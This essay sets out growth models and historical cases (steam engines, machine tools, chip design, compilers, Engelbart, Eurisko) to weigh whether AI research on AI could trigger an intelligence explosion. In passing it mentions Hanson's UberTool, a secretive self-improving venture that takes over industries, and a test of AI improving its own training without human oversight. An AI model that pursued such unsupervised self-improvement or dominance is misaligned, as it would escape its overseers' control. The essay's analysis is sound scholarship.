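# Has technology always improved itself, and is AI different? Feedback loops in the history of growth

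## What a technological feedback loop is and when it speeds up

People have always used tools to make better tools. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies likewise now use their systems to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Some researchers expect this to speed up AI progress, and perhaps the whole economy, beyond anything on record. Others see it as the latest example of a very old process.

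Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, and give chips and chip-design software as their example. They see AI as different in degree. Better design software still leaves engineers much of the work, whereas AI systems may take over a growing share of the research tasks that produce their successors, so that each advance would speed up more of the work behind the next one. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the loop makes progress faster or only keeps it going, since the word "loop" covers both.

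### Loose and strict definitions

A feedback loop is a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe that most technologies arguably have such loops, at least when the surrounding economy is included, and that AI has had them for a long time.

The term "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI systems improving AI systems, can also be too broad. Some writers use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues remark could fit almost any technology in human history. They contrast this with the strict definition used by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. In their *When AI builds itself*, the term means an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro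 and Clark add that no such system exists yet.

AI is nothing new under the loose definition, but it would be new under the strict one, because no earlier technology has designed its own successor without people. We can't infer much about growth from either definition, because a fully automated process could slow down and a partly automated one could speed up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that keeps getting faster with no increase in inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers or computing hardware.

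Many important technologies never come close to a feedback loop that speeds up. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of electric lights. Electric lights changed daily life, but once every house had them, people did not keep buying more.

### Growth that slows, holds steady or speeds up

The simplest mathematical description of a loop has a single variable. Let A stand for the level of a technology, for instance the number of calculations that a dollar's worth of computer can perform each second. The rate at which A improves is

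dA/dt = k × A^φ

where k is a constant and φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly today's level affects the pace of further improvement. Outside effort stays fixed: the same number of engineers work with the same budgets throughout. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from this equation too, with the letter r in place of φ, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what AI research on AI could lead to.

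Economists would call φ an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. If a farmer spreads 1 per cent more fertiliser and harvests 0.3 per cent more wheat as a result, the elasticity is 0.3. For φ, the input is the level of the technology and the output is the size of each year's improvement.

Growth rates compare that yearly improvement with the level already reached. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives

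growth rate = k × A^(φ − 1)

and everything turns on whether φ − 1 is negative, zero or positive.

If φ is below 1, the technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this is normal in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, where the elasticity is well below 1 and steady growth has required ever more research effort. If φ is exactly 1, the percentage stays constant and growth is exponential, as with a savings account at a fixed rate of interest. Economists consider this case a knife-edge, since the slightest change in φ makes growth slow down or accelerate. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. This growth is superexponential, and the acceleration is self-sustaining because it happens without any change in outside effort.

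Suppose a technology starts at a level of 1 and grows at 2 per cent a year, compounding continuously. The equation then gives these paths:

| φ | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate when the level has quadrupled | Time needed to quadruple | Level after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% a year | 1% a year | 100 years | 4 |
| 1 | 2% a year | 2% a year | about 69 years | about 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 2% a year | 4% a year | 50 years | infinite |

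In the last entry, where φ is 1.5, the first quadrupling takes 50 years, the next takes 25, the one after that 12.5, and so on. These periods never add up to more than 100 years, however many there are, so in the equation the technology quadruples infinitely many times within a century.

After 20 years, the levels on the three paths are 1.44, 1.49 and 1.56. Anyone who had only those two decades of data, with ordinary measurement error, would struggle to tell which path the technology was on.

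### Why nothing reaches infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Growth usually stops short of that because something runs out. An exponential curve often describes the start of a process well, but then crowding or scarcity slows growth and the curve bends into an S. The same can happen with a superexponential curve, though it may correctly describe a long stretch of improvement first.

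A less familiar reason is that going round a loop takes time. Ord's example is the howl of a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. Sound from the loudspeaker has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again, so if the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps, one about every tenth of a second. The equation above has no such steps, because in it each improvement, however tiny, is immediately available for making the next.

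The length of each round of improvement affects whether growth can become infinite in a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who design faster computers and then run on them. If they need two years to double computing speed, they then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and after four years their speed would become infinite. This is possible only because the time for each round shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that this holds in general, because if rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into a finite time, and each adds a finite amount.

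Each cycle of a real feedback loop takes some minimum time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They regard software as the faster loop because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately.

Even so, a φ above 1 could have serious consequences. With rounds of fixed length and φ equal to 2, Ord finds that growth still outruns every exponential, though it never becomes infinite. The infinity in the table is best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped applying. The practical question is how far growth accelerates before then, and φ may change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until that part nears its natural ceiling. For example, software that already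 uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its efficiency once.

The term "intelligence explosion" can mislead because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for something that could actually occur, in which AI advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

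### Who supplies the research effort

So far outside effort has stayed fixed and out of sight. For AI it is the heart of the matter, because a loop behaves very differently when the technology does its own research. The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that makes the effort explicit, and both Ord and Cunningham and colleagues build on it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero, because people find the easier ideas first. The φ in the simpler equation equals 1 − β, so it is always below 1.

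When people do the research, then, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. In most modern industries, those added researchers come from outside the loop. A better chip helps engineers design the next one, but it does not produce more engineers.

Now let the technology supply the effort. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people can, and let A measure how efficiently they run on a fixed stock of computing hardware, C. Doubling their efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can support, so L equals C × A. With that in place of L, the equation becomes

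dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and φ has gone up by λ. To take easy numbers, let β be 0.5 and λ be 1. With a fixed human workforce φ is 0.5, and the technology follows the top row of the table. With AI researchers φ is 1.5, and it follows the bottom row. The ideas are exactly as hard to find as before, and all that has changed is who looks for them.

The effect could be large because a digital workforce can grow much faster than a human one. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at even their present pace would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

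Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, with β at 1.2, then φ is only 0.8 and growth slows down even with no humans in the process. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists call the ratio of λ to β the returns to research, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles for each doubling of research effort. Growth accelerates only if this ratio is above 1, and in the two examples it is 2 and about 0.8. 80,000 Hours puts the same question in ordinary words by asking whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with no extra chips, would make the algorithms at least twice as good.

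The obvious weakness of counting AI researchers this way is that it treats a larger workforce as equivalent to a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that efficiency gains act like population growth among automated researchers, but treats capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, as a separate matter. The paper criticises the benchmark model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, one of the field's most accomplished researchers. The criticism seems fair, because a model based on headcount alone could overstate what many mediocre AI researchers would achieve, and it leaves out any gain from making them cleverer.

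### When people and machines share the work

Today's AI research falls between the two extremes because people and AI systems do it together. How much the AI contributes depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. A substitute can replace another input, as a dishwasher replaces a person at the sink. A complement is more useful when there is more of the other input. For example, a second oven adds little to a bakery with no spare bakers to use it. If AI systems mainly complement human researchers, a fixed number of humans will limit the feedback loop, however good the systems become.

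Cunningham and colleagues show how to calculate the total strength of a loop of this mixed kind by adding two effects. The first is the direct effect of existing technology on further progress, as in the Jones model. The second works through AI, as better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find further improvements in algorithms. The strength of this second effect is the product of the elasticities at each step, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole effect.

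For example, the direct effect might be 0.5. A 1 per cent gain in algorithms might also make AI systems 1 per cent more capable, which in turn raises the pace of improvement by 0.3 per cent. The total would then be 0.8, and progress would slow unless people added more effort from outside. If AI systems later took over more of the work and the 0.3 rose to 0.6, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration would sustain itself. The feedback loop exists in both cases, but it is stronger in the second. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts AI below the threshold of 1 for now.

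Even an AI loop above the threshold doesn't necessarily speed up growth across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most of what people pay for. A general-purpose technology, which spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, is more likely to have broad effects on growth. Electricity, for example, powers lights and refrigerators, and it made the radio and the computer possible. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the case that AI is different because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had.

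### The growth record in outline

The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling in size every 20 to 30 years, according to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as ten times that rate, or 30 per cent a year, at which the economy would double every two to three years.

Over much longer periods, the growth rate has risen. 80,000 Hours gives rough figures for the change from foraging to farming and then to industry. In the United States, by contrast, Jones reports that income per person has grown at roughly the same rate for 150 years. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes a chart of American incomes since 1870 in which a line rising by 2 per cent a year fits the whole period well, although the Great Depression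 and the Second World War both stand out.

Such figures are not enough to determine φ, because φ describes growth with outside effort fixed, and effort was not fixed. If it had been, the long rise would suggest a φ above 1, and the steady American rate a φ of exactly 1. But growth could also hold steady at 2 per cent if φ were well below 1 and the number of researchers kept rising to make up for it. Economists also dispute the early figures.

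| Period | Approximate growth |
|---|---|
| Before farming | Almost none |
| After the start of farming | Perhaps 0.1% a year |
| From the Industrial Revolution | Over 1% a year |
| United States, past 150 years | About 2% a year per person |

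## The case that technology has always improved technology

Under the loose definition of recursive self-improvement, AI is one of many technologies that have helped to improve themselves. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that such feedback loops have existed for centuries and have usually produced steady progress, which took a great deal of human effort, so a loop in AI is no reason by itself to expect anything different. The strength of this argument depends on what the older loops fed back into the process, what people still had to do, and why the loops did not keep speeding up.

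### Steam engines and coal

As miners dug deeper for coal in the early eighteenth century, water filled the pits. From 1712 they could pump it out with an engine invented by Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger. The engine filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Reheating the cylinder for every stroke wasted most of the fuel. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, where fuel was very cheap and the engine let miners reach far more coal than it burned.

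Coal also improved the engines by changing how iron was made. Once ironmasters learned to smelt with coke, which they made from coal, engine builders could cast large cylinders in cheap iron instead of brass. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. It needed a tightly fitting piston, but workshops could not yet bore a large cylinder accurately enough. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved this in the mid-1770s with a machine whose cutter travelled along a stiff bar supported at both ends. One of Watt's first commercial engines then went to Wilkinson's ironworks, where it helped to make iron by blowing air into a blast furnace.

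The engines supplied power, and people did nearly everything else. Miners cut the coal by hand, and mechanics such as Watt and Wilkinson worked out the improvements. Each improvement could also raise efficiency only once. After Watt had stopped the cylinder from cooling at every stroke, further savings had to come from other changes.

Steam took a long time to benefit the wider economy. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam early on were a small fraction of the economy. By then Newcomen's engine was more than a century old.

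### Machine tools

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal. A lathe spins the metal against a cutter, a milling machine moves it past a rotating cutter, and a grinding machine wears it down with an abrasive wheel. These machines make the parts of other machines, including new machine tools.

Machine tools also pass on their errors to what they make. In many lathes a long screw moves the cutter along, and any unevenness in that screw reappears in the screws the lathe cuts. To build a lathe more accurate than the one used to make it, skilled workers had to find such errors and correct them by hand. They could then use the better lathe to build other machines more accurately.

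The economist Nathan Rosenberg (1963) followed this process through American industry in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*. He thought economists paid too much attention to dramatic breakthroughs and neglected the small innovations that add up over time. Many small innovations in machine tools spread from one trade to the next.

Many of them began in firearms, where the government was a major producer as well as a customer. The armoury at Harper's Ferry had machines for die-forging, which hammers hot metal into a shaped mould, as early as 1827, and sewing-machine makers had taken up a version of it by 1856. At the Colt factory, the product even influenced the tools. The machines that made Colt's revolver had the same general arrangement of working parts around a centre as the revolver.

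Workers carried their skills from one industry to another. Albert Eames had worked in firearms before he became foundry foreman at the Wheeler and Wilson Sewing Machine Company. Around 1873 he introduced a moulding press there, which later became important in making hardware too. In 1878 Colonel Albert Pope produced his first bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. In England, the Coventry Sewing Machine Company had started making bicycles a decade earlier.

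Bicycles posed new problems for toolmakers. A ball bearing works well only if its balls are perfectly spherical, identical in diameter and hard, and only grinding could achieve all three. Manufacturers also developed new turret lathes, which hold several cutters on a revolving head, to form the hubs of bicycle wheels. Locomotive builders then used these lathes to make crankpins. By 1905 many factories that had made only bicycles five years earlier were mainly making cars. The car industry became the machine-tool makers' largest customer, buying 25 to 30 per cent of their output. It also gave them many successful mechanisms that they could adapt for their own machines.

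Rosenberg called this pattern technological convergence. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have little in common for their buyers, but their makers faced similar problems in cutting metal, so a solution in one trade could help the others. In *Technological change in ICT*, Bresnahan (2019) emphasizes collective learning, through which competing toolmakers build up a pool of knowledge. He applies the same analysis to computing.

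Improving one part of the system kept exposing weaknesses in another. At the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, the machines became so powerful that their cutters failed long before the machines reached full power, so engineers had to redesign the cutters.

The loop also needed more and more people. In 1820 American firms used virtually no machine tools, according to the economist Ross Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*. By 1930 the metalworking industries had about 1,050,000 of them. Thomson counted patents for metalworking lathes, the most common type of machine tool, and set them beside the number of machinists:

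| Period | Lathe patents a year | Machinists |
|---|---|---|
| 1846–56 | 4.4 | 33,700 |
| 1870–71 | 24.5 | 54,800 |
| 1890–91 | 54.0 | 186,800 |
| 1920–21 | 91.5 | 839,600 |

Between the first row and the last, patents rose about 21-fold and machinists about 25-fold. After 1870 the number of machinists grew roughly four times as much as the number of patents. This looks like the pattern in the Jones model, but it is weak evidence because most machinists were not inventors and a count of patents does not measure their quality. Thomson also notes that some of the most important early machines, such as the milling machine, had no patent.

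The feedback loop produced some of this human effort. Brown and Sharpe, which made both sewing machines and machine tools, trained workers who went on to found inventive firms of their own. Better tools thus helped produce more inventors, but only as fast as people could learn the trade.

### Chips that help design chips

Nobody could draw a modern computer chip by hand. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and software running on earlier generations of chips works out much of the detailed layout, simulates the result and checks for mistakes before a factory makes anything.

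The software engineer Ramez Naam used this loop in 2010 to argue against the idea of a runaway "singularity". Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the argument at length. Naam's example is the chip-maker Intel, where teams of people and computers design the next microprocessors. Faster chips give the teams more powerful computers, which let them run more sophisticated simulations and leave more of the design work to software.

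Naam observes that this has not made Intel grow ever faster. Google's revenue, workforce and number of servers were still growing in 2010, but by a smaller percentage than before. He reports the same of Intel and most other large technology companies. He concludes that negative feedback, in which growth creates obstacles to further growth, eventually slows positive feedback.

But a company's size is a poor measure of its technology. Intel's sales could slow because most potential customers already had computers, even while its chips kept improving at the same pace. Chip research provides better evidence for Naam's side. Cunningham and colleagues note that it has needed more and more effort, even though design software made each engineer more productive.

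Engineers also had to decide what to build, and faster simulation does little to shorten the construction of a new factory. A chip company can therefore speed up one stage of its work a great deal while the whole cycle speeds up much less.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Software can form a feedback loop without a manufacturing step. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a machine can carry out, and an optimising compiler also looks for ways to make the translated program run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, its developers can run it on its own code.

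The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of a compiler run on its own code in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI might improve itself. The debate was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky explains that an optimising compiler may make a program faster but must not change what it does. The first run therefore produces a faster compiler that compiles programs in exactly the same way. When developers run this new compiler on the original code, they get an identical copy, so the improvement ends after one step. Compiler developers use this as a test, because a copy that differs from the previous one points to a mistake.

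An exception would be a compiler that searches through so many possible improvements that it normally runs out of time. A faster version would search further and find more of them. Yudkowsky imagines that the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster. If searching 20 per cent more possibilities also finds 20 per cent more improvements, the next round adds 4 percentage points, the one after that 0.8, and so on. The total gain goes from 20 per cent to 24 and then 24.8, and never passes 25.

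Yudkowsky writes k for the size of each round's gain relative to the one before, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. In the compiler example k is 0.2. For any k below 1, the gains add up to

total gain = first gain / (1 − k)

and here 20 / 0.8 gives 25 per cent. With k at 0.9, the same start would lead to a total gain of 200 per cent. A loop can therefore be well worth having and still come to a stop. Only if k is 1 or more do the gains add up without limit.

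This threshold resembles the one for φ, but a technology with φ below 1 keeps improving because outside researchers keep working on it. Nobody adds anything to the compiler after the first round, so its improvement dies out.

The science-fiction author Ted Chiang also doubts that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely. In *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Olsen presents Chiang's essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" as a close examination of the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. The compiler is a good test of those assumptions because it literally improves itself, yet gains very little from doing so.

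### The whole economy as the improver

Naam and Vinding attribute technological improvement to systems of people and tools, not to a single machine or person. Naam argues that superhuman intelligence already exists in groups of people who collaborate, mostly electronically, using software and vast online stores of knowledge. These groups advance science in ways that no individual could. Vinding adds that computers already perform calculations beyond any human's ability in almost every field of design. On this view, human ingenuity has long been one component of a much larger system, though one with many roles.

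If so, replacing human programmers with AI may change less than it seems to. Vinding doubts that programmers are the main bottleneck in building better machines. Even if they are, he argues, a sudden millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy. To get past these, the agents would need better mines, factories and power stations, which in turn depend on other industries. They would have to improve the whole economy, which people and machines are already working on. Vinding therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

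The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because people and organisations need time to change how they work. Vinding's bottlenecks would slow the building of better AI, whereas these delays would slow its effects on the rest of the economy even if AI itself improved quickly.

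History gives this group some support. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and finds no true singularity among them. Printing, for example, made copying ideas far cheaper, but it took decades to spread and societies adapted. However, we can learn little about self-improvement from most of these cases, because a printing press does not design presses. Makrehchi proposes a more direct test, in which evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight would count against continuity. None of the older technologies could have met that condition, so we cannot infer from their record what would happen if AI did.

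### Engelbart's plan and the unchanged mind

In 2008 Hanson asked why a deliberate attempt to build a strong feedback loop had failed. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson wrote that tools commonly help improve other tools, and that a set of tools sometimes improves unusually fast, but that these bursts usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

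Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, came closest to the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart set out to use computers for "augmenting human intellect". In a passage from his paper that appears in slides by Nielsen (2015), he rejects "isolated clever tricks" in favour of a way of life that combines human intuition with powerful concepts, good notation and electronic aids. His team was to build tools that would help it build better tools.

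In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson notes that the team's tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. He doubts that a look at future software would have helped much, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Rosenberg found something similar in the machine shops. Hanson then asks why, if the UberTool plan looked unreasonable, anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single one, to succeed at something similar.

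Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had left out the most important part, the human mind. Most of the effort in writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments, and very little into using the typewriter. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share tenfold, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. A word processor cannot change the parts of the brain that come up with the ideas. Inventing new software depends on the same hidden mental work, so only a small part of the gain from better computers went back into improving them further. Yudkowsky suggested that the outcome might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

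Yudkowsky's second explanation concerns the size of the team. Engelbart depended on the outside world for chips, electricity and most new ideas in computing. He calculated that if a group creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own productivity speeds up its total progress by just 0.5 per cent. Nobody would notice so small an advantage. A tool that was itself a mind could change this by taking over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders do.

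Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to our mental architecture should count as recursive, since many important innovations give people something new to improve deliberately, and each of these makes it easier to improve everything else. Yudkowsky replied that his 10 per cent referred to computers as an aid to intelligence, and that only improvements which help to make further improvements matter for a runaway loop. Neither had measurements of this, so Yudkowsky's percentages illustrate how a loop could be weak but are guesses about how weak it was.

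The transcript *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* calls it a fallacy to argue that the explosion has not begun because individual people are no more intelligent than before. Networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and both the networks and the machines are improving. The transcript predicts that human programmers will gradually drop out as they review the work of machine programmers less and less often. It shares Naam's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the explosion is already under way.

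This reply has some merit, because a better network can do more even if its members stay the same. But it doesn't establish how much more. If each person in the network still needs a week to think through a hard problem, faster messages save only the time people used to spend waiting for one another.

A program from the 1980s shows that access to one's own thinking is not enough to sustain self-improvement either. Eurisko, by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, worked with rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". It could change these rules, and also the rules by which it changed them. It helped design circuits and became champion at a war game called *Traveller* without ever having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered its feedback loop more closed than any before it. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to prune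 its rules.

Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options in a search. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory of what went wrong and had acted on it in his next project, Cyc, a long effort to write everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. On either account, Eurisko could rewrite itself freely but was not good enough at finding changes worth making.

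### Loops of different strength

These cases refute the simplest argument for an intelligence explosion, that any technology able to improve itself must do so faster and faster. The compiler alone is a sufficient counterexample, because its gains stop even though it takes part directly in its own improvement, needs no new hardware and can repeat the process within minutes.

These examples do not show that every loop is weak, because technologies differ in how much they contribute to their own improvement. Steam engines supplied power for making better engines, but no ideas. Chip-design software does a real part of the design work, and an AI system that could do research would do more. Vinding's observation that machines already do much of the intellectual work can therefore support either side. He can point out that decades of superhuman calculation have brought no explosion, while his opponents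 can answer that the share of the work left to humans limited progress, and that AI may shrink that share.

Steady progress also doesn't prove that the old loops had little effect. As ideas got harder to find, adding researchers made up for part of the difficulty, and better tools probably made up for some of the rest. Without computers, today's chip engineers might be making no progress at all. When a loop keeps growth from slowing, the growth rate just looks steady, so the loop's effect is easy to underestimate.

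Hanson chose Engelbart's story to ask whether a small group could race ahead of everyone else. It suggests that this is very hard when most progress comes from outside the group, but it is weaker evidence about how fast everyone could advance together. Computer mice did take over the world, as Yudkowsky remarked, but as one of many improvements that fed into ordinary economic growth.

Naam and Vinding avoid this problem when they treat the whole economy as the improver, because a world economy has nothing outside it to depend on. But that economy has not always grown at the same rate. Hanson counts at most three bursts, yet each changed the pace of growth for good. Elsewhere in the debate, he gives the examples of humans displacing chimps, farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming. Vinding accepts that the world economy has sharply sped up before and that some people expect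 it to do so again. He doubts that it will, mainly because of recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware, but those trends cover a very short part of the record.

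## The case that AI would resume a long historical acceleration

The longer record looks very different from the recent trends that Vinding relies on. Davidson estimates that the world economy of ten thousand years ago took about 3,000 years to double. Growth has since become perhaps 100 times faster. Some economists explain this acceleration with a feedback loop between ideas and population. Better ideas about farming, tools and health let a society produce more, the extra output kept more people alive, and the larger population came up with more ideas.

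On this account, growth stopped speeding up when richer families began having fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restore the feedback loop if extra output could instead fund AI systems that find ideas as well as people do. Like Naam and Vinding, supporters of this view treat the whole economy as the system that improves itself. They also try to explain why growth sped up for thousands of years and then settled at a steady pace.

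### Why a larger population grows faster

The economist Michael Kremer put the loop into a short mathematical model. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, begins with the fact that people can share ideas without using them up. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether ten families use it or ten million. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them all. If P is the population and g is each person's research productivity, then

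growth rate of technology = g × P

The other half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that the food supply limits population. Because land is fixed, each extra farmer adds less to the harvest than the one before. Population rises when income per person is above the level that keeps it steady, and falls when income is below that level. The theory predicts that better technology raises incomes only for a time and eventually leads to a larger population that is not much richer (Ashraf and Galor, 2011, *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*). This fits the broad pattern that Jones (1999) set out to explain in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* Living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, while technology improved and population grew enormously.

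To see how many more people a better technology can feed, suppose that the elasticity of output is two-thirds for labour and one-third for land. If technology improves by 1 per cent, population can rise by 3 per cent, because the extra workers add 2 per cent to output and the technology adds 1. Output and population have then both risen by 3 per cent, and income per person is back where it started. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology:

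growth rate of population = 3 × g × P

Since 3 and g are constants, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. A population of 100 million growing by 0.05 per cent a year would grow by 0.1 per cent a year at 200 million and by 0.2 per cent at 400 million. The first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500 and the third 250, so in the equation the population becomes infinite after 2,000 years.

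Growth would still accelerate if ideas got harder to find, though this simple version assumes they don't. Kremer also considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and so a smaller percentage each time. Doubling the population then raises its growth rate by about 59 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in the simple version. Unlike in the chip industry, the loop itself supplies the extra people needed to solve harder problems.

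Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people went with annual growth that was faster by about half a percentage point. Researchers dispute the early figures, but the estimates Kremer used give these averages:

| Period | Average population growth |
|---|---|
| 200,000 to 10,000 BCE | Less than 0.001% a year |
| 10,000 BCE to the year 1 | 0.037% a year |
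| The year 1 to 1600 | 0.073% a year |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% a year |

Kremer concludes that people were an essential part of the loop that sped up technology. He calculates that if technology had sped up by itself, with each invention making others easier and population merely following, then φ, the strength of technology's effect on its own improvement, would have to be about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and a φ of 4 would have made its growth rate eight times higher, but no such increase occurred.

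### Regions that the sea cut off

World population gives only one history to test the model on, and many other things changed along with it. Kremer therefore also tested the model on regions that were separated at the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. People on either side then had almost no contact until European voyages around 1500. If all the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest began with the most people and should have advanced furthest.

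| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology levels followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but less advanced technology than Eurasia. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, but they had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. The Tasmanians had none of these, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools, which archaeologists know their ancestors had. On the much smaller Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

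Kremer calculates that if initial population had no effect on technology, the four regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

This is suggestive, but four or five regions are a small sample. Large land masses may also have had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The model also predicts population densities less well than it predicts rankings. When Kremer adjusted it to match the population density of Eurasia and Africa, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated figure.

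### A model that reaches infinity in 2047

Kremer's equation gives a smooth curve, whereas plagues, wars and lucky inventions repeatedly pushed real history off course. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built such shocks into a model of the world economy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adapted mathematics that financial economists use for the unpredictable movements of share prices. Informally, the model is

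growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is the world's yearly output and s reflects how much of it people reinvest. The term δ (delta) mainly covers steady losses, as machines wear out and people forget skills. The exponent B plays the same part as φ − 1 in the simple growth equation, so growth tends to speed up if B is above zero.

A shock at any moment changes the size of the economy, and therefore all its later growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the same work, shows 20 simulated histories that start from the same point in 10,000 BCE. In one of them the economy becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, as if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years early and other discoveries had followed from it. In others the economy is still finite in the year 5000 CE.

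Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars a year. In the preferred version B is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the main part of the growth rate by nearly half. Starting from the 2019 economy, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, and the 95 per cent confidence range for that date is 16 years either way. The chance of avoiding infinity is about one in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible.

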